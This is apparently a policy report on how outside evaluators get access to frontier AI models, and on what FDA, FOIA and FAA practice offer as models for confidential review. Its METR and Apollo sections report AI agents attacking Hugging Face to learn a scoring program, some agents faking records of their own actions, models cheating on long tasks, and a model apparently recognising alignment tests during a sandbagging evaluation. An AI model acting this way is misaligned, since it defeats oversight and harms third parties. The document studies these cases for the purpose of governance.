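METR and Apollo Research have the best-documented access under such contracts. Both tested OpenAI's o3, as did Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). For later models, the main sources are METR's reports, the survey by Charnock and colleagues, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

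| Model or system | Evaluator | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR and Apollo | The model's reasoning traces | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents (March 2026) | METR | Three weeks for one staff member | METR |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Apollo | Reasoning traces | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final and helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; written answers about the model | METR |
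| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents (October 2026) | METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks for one employee of each | METR |

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can change how evaluators interpret a test result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly, if it understood that a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the reasoning samples that it suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison cases. The traces make the result less reassuring, since the model may have behaved well because it thought someone was testing it. This is OpenAI's account of Apollo's work, and OpenAI had little to gain from including the less flattering finding.

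METR's reports on OpenAI models begin with a note on independence. In the note for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" of the text. The earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the same note. The communications staff's role is worrying because, unlike the lawyers and engineers who can identify a trade secret, they mostly look after the company's reputation.

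OpenAI nevertheless approved some awkward findings. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The second figure was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. OpenAI's approval of findings that showed how much of its model's apparent ability depended on cheating suggests that it was not trying to hide bad news, although outsiders can see only the reports it approved.

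### Access after an incident

The fullest account of an investigation under contract is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which details the terms for investigating OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, agreed on the scope with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

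OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, it invited them back on August 5 and 6. When they noted in their second draft report that the data were still incomplete, OpenAI invited them again on August 15 and 16 and provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

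The extra visits gave the investigators a larger set of transcripts, which mattered because a sample of agents chosen for signs of intrusion cannot show how many others stayed out of it. They could now trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions.

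Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR acknowledges that the analysis contained errors and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. More time would have helped, and so would a capable model from another developer, if OpenAI had allowed one to read the transcripts.

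OpenAI withheld several things:

- The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.
- They quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others.
- OpenAI removed some numbers and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

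The agreed scope covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and went further into OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. The day before the agreement, METR published a list of questions for investigations of this kind. The agreed scope left out three of its topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour.

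Other evaluators could copy two of the terms. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the main terms of their access. The report also opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check the statement, but the investigators would have had to change it if OpenAI had cut something important without agreeing on how to describe the cut.

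### Current access and the AEF-1 standard

Most evaluators get less access than the investigators did. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports by developers and evaluators for their January 2026 paper and found no case in which an outside evaluator had more than 20 business days. They also found no outside test with white-box access to a closed model, and no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than the broad description in their lowest Access Level. Developers had sometimes offered fine-tuning or word probabilities, but the paper's examples date from 2022 and 2023.

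Developers sometimes shared very little information about their own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may grant more access than they make public. But five months later, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still limited to querying the model and seeing its reasoning, and the three-week exercises on monitoring systems were also shorter than 20 business days.

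Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on common demands. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND among the Forum's founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

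According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators learn about the model's standing instructions, training and known weaknesses, and about the developer's own test results, where relevant. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the evaluator should be able to as well.

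The word "sufficient" in AEF-1 is open to interpretation, so a developer could accept the principle while disputing every application of it. The standard is mainly useful in negotiation. A small evaluator that asks for internal test results on its own can look unreasonable, but the same request is harder to dismiss when METR and RAND support it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also used AEF-1 to compare projects, though the standard fitted some of them imperfectly.

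### Dependence on renewed access

An evaluator can test a developer's next model only if the developer invites it back. Critics argue that this dependence prevents the evaluator from being independent, whatever the contract says. Even if the developer never makes a threat, the evaluator knows that it might not be invited back after a harsh report.

METR has supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it says it relies on good relationships with companies and knew its conduct might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It adds that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also uses its joint evaluations to pilot arrangements for outside testing, which gives it another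 reason to maintain these relationships.

Confidentiality can also affect what evaluators say outside their reports. Under METR's policy, staff should not use non-public information when commenting on developers. They may compare two models' published results, but they should avoid remarking informally that no company is close to a particular ability. The rule is sensible because such a remark would reveal what METR had seen, but it also means that the people who know most about unreleased models often cannot discuss them freely.

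Defenders of the current system can point to the unwelcome findings that METR has published. Its staff found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR still reviewed Anthropic's risk reports later in the year, after the exercise there. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, and a developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody believes. Without these arrangements, the public would know less about the Hugging Face attack.

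These replies are reasonable, but they do not remove the dependence. It probably has the least effect on hard results such as test scores, which an evaluator can't soften without lying. It can more easily affect what a summary emphasizes or whether an evaluator contests a redaction, and that influence is harder for readers to detect. METR deserves credit for admitting this, which is a good reason to read the tone of such reports with some caution.

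More money would not solve the problem of access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. The fund would help evaluators who now depend on fees from one developer, but each company would still choose which evaluators get access.

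A longer contract would help more. If a developer promised an evaluator access to every major model for three years, on terms fixed in advance, it could not end the relationship over one unwelcome report. Developers could also let an independent body choose the evaluator. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport-accident investigators have. The commenter wanted this required by law if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

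### How contracts do on the five questions

- Depth: adequate for many questions about dangerous abilities, at least at OpenAI, which has provided helpful-only versions and raw reasoning. It is inadequate for detecting hidden abilities or deception if the evaluator needs to look inside the network.
- Time: usually too short. Apollo's week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have left little room to design a new test, and even the Hugging Face investigators needed two extra visits to get good data.
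- Information: uneven. The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, while METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had to rely partly on a one-line assurance.
- Freedom to report: the weakest point in OpenAI's published terms, because it can refuse approval without a deadline or a stated reason. In practice it has let evaluators publish critical findings.
- Effect: possible, but rarely documented. The clearest case is gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Outside reviewers, including METR, recommended changes to OpenAI's tests of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. OpenAI changed the tests, listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A contract could require a response like that to every evaluation, before release.

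## Giving secrets to a government agency: the law, and how the FDA applies it

A federal employee who leaks a developer's secret can go to prison, whereas a private evaluator who does so could face a lawsuit for breach of contract. American agencies have long collected confidential information from the companies they regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reads a company's test data and manufacturing methods before deciding whether the company may sell a new drug in the United States. Several writers have proposed the FDA as a model for AI.

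After a developer gives material to an agency, the material may leak, a journalist may request it under freedom-of-information law, or Congress may later decide that the public should see it. Different rules govern each case.

### Leaks by officials

The Trade Secrets Act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information they learned through their official duties, "to any extent not authorized by law". It covers information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work" or finances. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and offenders also lose their jobs.

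The Act has two gaps that matter for AI testing. First, it covers federal employees and a few others, but not contractors in general. An agency that hires a private evaluator to help test a model therefore has to bind that evaluator another way, usually by contract. Second, the Act punishes only unauthorized disclosure, so another law can permit the agency to publish a company's secrets.

Prosecutions under the Act are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, showed two in fiscal year 2026, as of August. That could mean officials seldom leak business secrets, or that prosecutors seldom pursue those who do.

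### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 of the Act allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential.

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here than in a lawsuit between companies. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1983 that a trade secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. The court later ruled that an airbag's features and performance did not qualify. By that reasoning, weights and training methods would probably be trade secrets, but a finding that a model can plan a cyberattack probably would not, because it describes the model's performance. To withhold the finding from the public, the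 agency would have to treat it as confidential commercial information.

The Supreme Court made that easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts the facts. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps every year. Agriculture released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. Under the test courts had used since 1974, it had to show that disclosure would probably cause the stores "substantial competitive harm". After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, but a grocery trade group appealed in its place and won.

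The Supreme Court held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and requires no proof of competitive harm. It decided the case on the facts that stores did not customarily disclose these figures and that the department had promised for decades to keep them private. The Court left open whether the government's promise was necessary.

*Argus Leader* changed the law less for voluntary AI testing than for information that companies must submit. Since 1992, the Washington appeals court had protected information that a company gave the government voluntarily, as long as the company did not customarily publish it. *Argus Leader* applied a similar rule to the whole country and to required submissions.

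A developer can prepare for a FOIA request before it hands anything over. The Justice Department's guide describes what courts have looked for since 2019:

- They look for much the same precautions as in a trade-secret lawsuit, such as limited access and NDAs, and for confidentiality markings.
- They want specific evidence of this under oath. In one case, a judge disregarded objections from companies because most were unsworn.
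- Some judges treat the lack of a government promise as one factor among several, while others assume that a promise is necessary. It can be implied, but a written one avoids the argument.
- If the agency has announced that it will publish the information, the company usually loses. A California judge treated a loan form's mention of FOIA as a warning of possible disclosure.

To withhold a record, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm. The federal appeals court in New York looks for harm to the company's commercial interests, while a federal trial court in northern California has held that the loss of privacy is enough. The New York court could therefore order the release of a record that the California court would let the agency withhold.

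The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the broader exemption could make some companies more willing to share information with the government. But Justice Breyer, who disagreed with part of the ruling, thought FOIA should remain available for investigating the relationship between government and business, even when both would prefer secrecy. His concern applies to voluntary AI testing, already the subject of a FOIA dispute in 2026. The developer may want to hide an embarrassing result, and the agency may also prefer secrecy so that the developer will come back.

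FOIA allows an agency to withhold exempt information but does not require it to, though the Trade Secrets Act often does. Before 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Act forbids an agency to release anything within Exemption 4 unless another law authorizes the release. Now that the exemption is broader, the Act may no longer cover all of it, in which case an agency could lawfully choose whether to release the rest. A company that learns of a planned release can file what lawyers call a reverse FOIA suit to stop it.

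### Test results and the CRADA statute

Exemption 4 may not protect the results of an agency's own AI tests, because it covers only information that the agency obtained from a person outside the government. The Justice Department's guide cites a 1969 case about hearing aids that the Veterans Administration had tested. The court held that the exemption didn't cover the test data, because only the hearing aids had come from outside. Similarly, when an agency tests an AI model, the developer supplies the model but the agency produces the scores. A developer could argue that the transcripts came from outside because its model generated them, but it couldn't be sure of winning.

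A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can close this gap. Under section 3710a in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project, but no money, and its partner contributes resources that may include money. The statute treats two kinds of information differently:

| Information | Protection |
|---|---|
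| Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the partner | The government may not disclose it |
| Results of the joint work that would be confidential if they had come from the partner | The laboratory's director may protect them for up to 5 years, including from FOIA requests |

Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the protection of results to 30 years if the technology, such as nuclear, may need that long to reach the market.

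The time limits suit an invention that the partner hopes to sell, but they fit safety findings badly. A laboratory could keep evidence that a model is dangerous from the public for five years, by which time the developer would probably have retired the model. Under the statute, the director "may" protect results but doesn't have to, so the laboratory can publish them instead. A CRADA for AI testing should therefore specify which results the laboratory will publish and when.

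Evaluators who lend their test questions to an agency may have less protection than developers. Courts have held that a noncommercial scientist's research design is neither a trade secret nor commercial information. Exemption 4 therefore might not cover a university group's questions, while a company that sells similar tests would have a much stronger claim. Joining a CRADA would not necessarily help the university, because the CRADA statute borrows its definition of confidential information from FOIA.

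### When the government changes the rules

Congress can also change the rules after a company has submitted its secrets. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish much of this kind of data and to use one company's data when judging another company's application. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

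The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific about health and safety data | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that qualified as trade secrets and that the company had marked as such | A taking, if Monsanto did not get adequate compensation |
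| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but public access to most health and safety data | No taking |

Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act to protect its earliest data. The Court replied that the Act is not "a guarantee of confidentiality", since it punishes only disclosures that the law has not authorized. Monsanto submitted its latest data knowing the conditions, because it wanted permission to sell its products.

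An AI developer should therefore ask for an explicit promise of confidentiality before it submits anything, and mark what it considers secret. Even with a promise, compensation may be its only remedy. The Court held that Monsanto could seek compensation from the government but could not get an order stopping the EPA from using or publishing the data. Compensation might be adequate for a pesticide study with a known cost, but it would be a poor remedy for published model weights, because nobody could recall them.

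The Supreme Court later limited the *Monsanto* bargain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop without compensation as a condition of letting the farmer sell the rest. The Court reasoned that selling raisins was not a special benefit for the government to grant, and it distinguished raisins from the hazardous pesticides in *Monsanto*. If Congress ever made developers publish their secrets as a condition of selling a frontier model, judges would have to decide whether permission to sell the model was a special benefit, as with pesticides, or not, as with raisins. A duty to show the secrets to an agency in confidence should be much easier to defend.

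The Court in *Monsanto* also found that the Trade Secrets Act gave the company no assurance that the EPA would not consult its data internally when reviewing a competitor's product. By the same logic, if one developer showed an agency an unusual way in which its model had failed, the agency could test other developers' models for the same failure without revealing its source. An agency should keep that freedom in its agreements.

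### What a drug company shows the FDA

The FDA receives information about a drug long before the company asks to sell it. To test a new drug on people, a company generally has to file an investigational application that includes its plan for the trial, and the FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. The agency therefore knows which trials a company planned, and what each was supposed to measure, before anyone knows the results.

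When the company wants to sell the drug, it files a much larger application. Part 314 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires the company to describe how it makes the drug and to submit its animal studies, human trials and statistical analyses. It must also report other relevant safety information from any source. The application must include data on individual patients, with full records for those who died during a trial or left it because of a harmful reaction. The FDA's statisticians can therefore repeat the company's calculations instead of relying on its summary.

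A team of doctors, chemists, toxicologists and statisticians reads the application, and inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug has priority. The initial check before acceptance takes up to 60 more days. In publicly documented cases, outside evaluators of AI models have had at most 20 business days.

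The reviewers are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. Section 331(j) of Title 21 makes it a separate crime for anyone, inside or outside the government, to profit from a secret method or process that the FDA learned through its legal powers, or to reveal it to anyone other than the health department, the courts or Congress. The FDA's regulation, section 20.61, uses the narrow definition of a trade secret from the 1983 case but also protects confidential commercial information. Ethics rules also prevent most reviewers from owning shares in drug companies.

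The FDA often asks outside scientists for advice on a difficult application. It appoints them to an advisory committee as special government employees, which makes them subject to the same secrecy rules as its permanent staff. They must declare their financial interests, and they can use confidential material only for their work with the agency. The committee usually debates and votes in public, using briefing papers that the company and the FDA publish in advance. It can close part of a meeting to discuss trade secrets. An AI agency could appoint academic experts in the same way, which would close the Trade Secrets Act's gap for contractors.

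Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the FDA normally keeps even the existence of a drug application secret until it approves the drug, unless the company has already made the application public. After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has 30 days to post its main review documents. These must include a summary that records any serious disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Manufacturing methods and exact formulas stay secret. The company can ask for redactions, but the agency writes the review and decides what to publish. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, by contrast, OpenAI has to approve an evaluator's report.

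### Drug master files

Suppose a chemical supplier uses a secret process to make an active ingredient and sells the ingredient to a pill maker. The pill maker has to satisfy the FDA that the ingredient is safe and consistent, but the supplier fears that the pill maker would copy the process. The supplier can instead describe the process in a drug master file, a confidential submission that it sends directly to the FDA.

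It works as follows, according to the regulation as FindLaw reproduces it and the FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* (1989):

1. The supplier sends the FDA a description of its process, facilities and quality controls. No law requires it to do so. The FDA checks the format and gives the file a number.
2. The supplier writes a letter of authorization, which permits the FDA to consult the file for a named customer's application. The customer includes a copy in its application.
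3. The FDA reviews the relevant parts of the file along with the application. It never approves or rejects the file on its own.
4. If the reviewers find a problem, they explain it to the supplier. They tell the customer only the general subject of the problem.
5. If the supplier changes anything in the file, it has to notify the customers who rely on it.

The same method works for other parts of a product. The FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* explains that a packaging manufacturer can give its information to the drug company directly, or put it in a master file if it considers the information proprietary.

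*Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), a set of slides by an FDA supervisor, gives an invented example of a letter that covers too much. A supplier's file lists two factories, one of which the FDA has never inspected. The customer buys only from the other one, but the letter of authorization covers the whole file, so the FDA assumes the customer uses both and declines to approve the drug. The supplier fixes the problem by writing a new letter that names only the factory the customer uses.

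Applicants run into similar trouble in practice. *The FDA's Best Tips For Avoiding Drug Master File Setbacks*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, cites an FDA figure that 16% of generic drug applications had a problem with "hidden facilities", which appeared in a master file but not in the application. The applicant is responsible for a product it cannot fully inspect, and only the FDA has all the information about it.

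A master file could be useful for AI because companies often build products on models they did not train. For example, a company selling a medical chatbot might need approval but not know how the developer trained the underlying model or what its internal tests found. The developer could file that information with the agency and authorize the agency to use it when reviewing the chatbot. An evaluator could also file its test questions, so officials could check their quality without showing them to the developer. As with drugs, the file would have to state exactly which version of the model each customer used.

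### What journal readers missed

The best evidence for this kind of review comes from a study of antidepressants. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 approved drugs with the published literature. The drug companies had registered 74 trials involving 12,564 patients with the FDA. The researchers looked up how the FDA had judged each trial and searched for a matching journal article.

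| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Results appeared positive in 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%. The FDA had found positive results in 38 of 74, or 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

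Unlike journal readers, the FDA had the plans for the trials in advance, so it knew which results were missing from the journals and could notice when an article emphasized a different measure from the one the company had originally chosen. An AI evaluator who sees only the tests that a developer chooses to report is in much the same position as a journal reader. To fix this, the developer could give the evaluator a list of planned safety tests before running them and later supply the results of every test on the list.

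The study has limits as evidence for secrecy. It treated the FDA's judgement of each trial as correct, and it covered only approved drugs. It was also possible only because the FDA had released its reviews. While the trial results were still confidential, the agency knew about the failed trials but most doctors did not. In a 2022 follow-up on four newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues still found bias in the journals, though less than before.

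### Mistakes that secrecy can hide

Critics of confidential review argue that outsiders can't correct a regulator's mistakes if they can't see its evidence. This has been a particular problem with drugs the FDA refused to approve. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the FDA's confidential refusal letters with the companies' press releases, in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors*. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned it. The FDA knew these announcements were misleading investors and patients, but secrecy rules discouraged it from correcting them.

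In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy, although several of its own reviewers doubted that the evidence was good enough. The journalist Charles Seife sued for material the agency had redacted from the company's study reports. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against him in 2022 because the company had kept the information confidential and disclosure would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. The FDA had published its reviewers' objections, so the public knew about the dispute but could not see all the data behind it.

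The FDA's review of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, exposed a different weakness. In November 2020 no member of the advisory committee voted that the company's main trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it the following June. The public could see this disagreement because the committee had voted openly, but it took a later congressional investigation to find that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to document some of their contacts. A government AI tester that relies on good relations with developers could have the same problem, so it should keep a record of its contacts with them.

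European regulators have shown that an agency can publish much more. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes companies' clinical reports after it decides on their drugs. Companies can propose redactions of commercially confidential information, but the agency decides whether to accept them, and it does not generally regard trial results as confidential. Readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for a competing product. The agency suspended most publication between 2018 and 2023, which suggests that openness is expensive as well as legally difficult. The FDA also moved in this direction in 2025, when it started publishing its refusal letters with redactions.

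The European policy seems a better model for AI than the FDA's traditional secrecy. A model's weights and training methods can stay confidential indefinitely, like a drug's manufacturing process, while the agency publishes safety results soon after its decision. For AI, the agency would also need to withhold any attack instructions in the test transcripts.

### What depends on the power to refuse

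A drug company tolerates the FDA's questions because it cannot legally sell a new drug without approval. Most of what makes the FDA's access meaningful depends on this power:

| Question | What the FDA has | Without the power to refuse approval |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Patient-level data, manufacturing details and inspections | The agency sees what the company offers, unless another law compels more |
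| Time | Most of a year, while the company waits | The company can launch before the review ends |
| Information | Plans and results for the company's trials, including failures | The company can leave out bad results |
| Freedom to report | Control over its own published reviews, within secrecy law | Possible, if a statute or agreement provides for it |
| Effect | The company cannot sell the drug | The agency can warn the company and perhaps the public |

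Drug master files also depend, indirectly, on the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market. No law requires suppliers to create them, but a supplier without one could lose customers who need approval for their drugs. Criminal penalties for leaks don't depend on that power. Congress could make it a crime for anyone to reveal secrets about a frontier model that they learned through government testing, even if the testing agency couldn't block the model's release.

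A regulator with the power to refuse a drug can become too cautious, because the harm patients may suffer while waiting for a good drug attracts less attention than the harm from a bad one. Companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's drug review in return for target dates for its decisions, and critics think this puts the agency under pressure to approve. Aviation regulators face a related problem because they leave part of certification to the manufacturers' own staff.

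### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, was an early advocate of regulating software this way. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and require approval before companies could use the most dangerous ones. Stein and Dunlop (2023) developed the idea for large general-purpose models in *Safe Before Sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They recommend that developers be required to prove their models are safe, that regulators examine the evidence directly, and that industry fees pay for the work. They also recommend scrutiny throughout a model's life instead of one examination before launch.

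The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, similarly argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA has the leverage to demand information because it controls market entry, and that this has helped build a field of expertise in drug testing. AI evaluators currently have neither this leverage nor such well-established methods.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?*. Carpenter is a historian of the FDA, and Ezell also co-wrote the argument that black-box access is insufficient for audits. They doubt that the approval model would work for frontier AI if lawmakers simply copied it, for several reasons:

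- It is hard to define the product. A pill has a fixed formula, while a developer can keep changing a model, and other companies can retrain it or connect it to new tools.
- Nobody knows all the harms to test for, or how likely they are. A drug trial usually looks for an effect on a particular disease.
- The harm can spread to people who never chose to use the product.
- Many companies may share responsibility for one AI system.

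These objections are serious, but drug regulation has partial answers to some of them. A drug company needs permission for significant manufacturing changes, and an AI agency could similarly require a new review when a developer retrains a model or gives it more powerful tools. Master files help when several companies contribute to a product. The lack of reliable tests is the hardest problem. An approval based on weak tests could make the public overconfident. Large developers might also find it easier than small ones to pay for the process.

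Timing is another difficulty, because an AI model, unlike a drug on a laboratory shelf, can cause harm before its developer sells it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and a review just before release would have come too late to prevent that. The FDA's rules for human trials are a better precedent than its rules for final approval, because they require a company to submit its plans before the first risky use. For AI, the equivalent would be a review before a developer lets a powerful new model act on its own inside the company.

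## Aviation: delegated review and protected safety reports

An American manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA therefore has much the same leverage over Boeing as the FDA has over a drug company, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers.

Aviation has two other arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Pilots and airlines voluntarily report their own mistakes under legal protection, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes with help from the companies involved. These two arrangements and delegated review rest on different laws and have failed in different ways, though people who cite aviation as a model for AI tend to conflate them.

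### How the FAA delegates certification

To have a design certified, a manufacturer shows the FAA its engineering data, safety analyses and test results, much of which would be valuable to competitors. Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection to a qualified private person. *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (FAA, 2005) explains that the agency used this power to create its current programme for companies.

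A company in the programme sets up a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) attaches conditions:

- The FAA approves a manual that lists what the unit may do.
- The company must give the unit's members enough authority, and must not let conflicting duties interfere with their work for the FAA.
- The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records "at any time and for any reason", and may end the arrangement for any reason.
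- The company must tell the FAA about any condition that could make a product unsafe.

The FAA argues that delegating routine work frees its own staff for new technology and the most safety-critical questions, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress. The FAA had about 40 people in the Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners.

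Delegation also solves the confidentiality problem. A Boeing engineer already knows Boeing's secrets, so nothing has to leave the company. The weakness is that the engineer's salary and promotion depend on the company whose work he or she is checking.

### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and this made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to present the plane as familiar.

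The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but they quote Boeing's internal records at length. In the table, "representatives" are Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
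| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing; no rule required Boeing to share the test |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, speed trim, to avoid "greater certification and training impact"; a representative agreed | That MCAS existed, usually as a change to speed trim |
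| 2015–2016 | Representatives asked about faulty sensors and repeated activation | Nothing from the representative who raised concerns in 2016 |
| March 30, 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds; hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who granted the request did not know about the redesign |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submitted two safety analyses that covered MCAS | The FAA had reserved both for its own approval, but now delegated that approval to Boeing |

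The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly identified the system to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that they sometimes did. But the FAA received the information in pieces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. Boeing also had not updated some of them after changing the design. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA staff involved in test flights knew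 about the redesign, but the certification engineers and the people deciding on pilot training did not.

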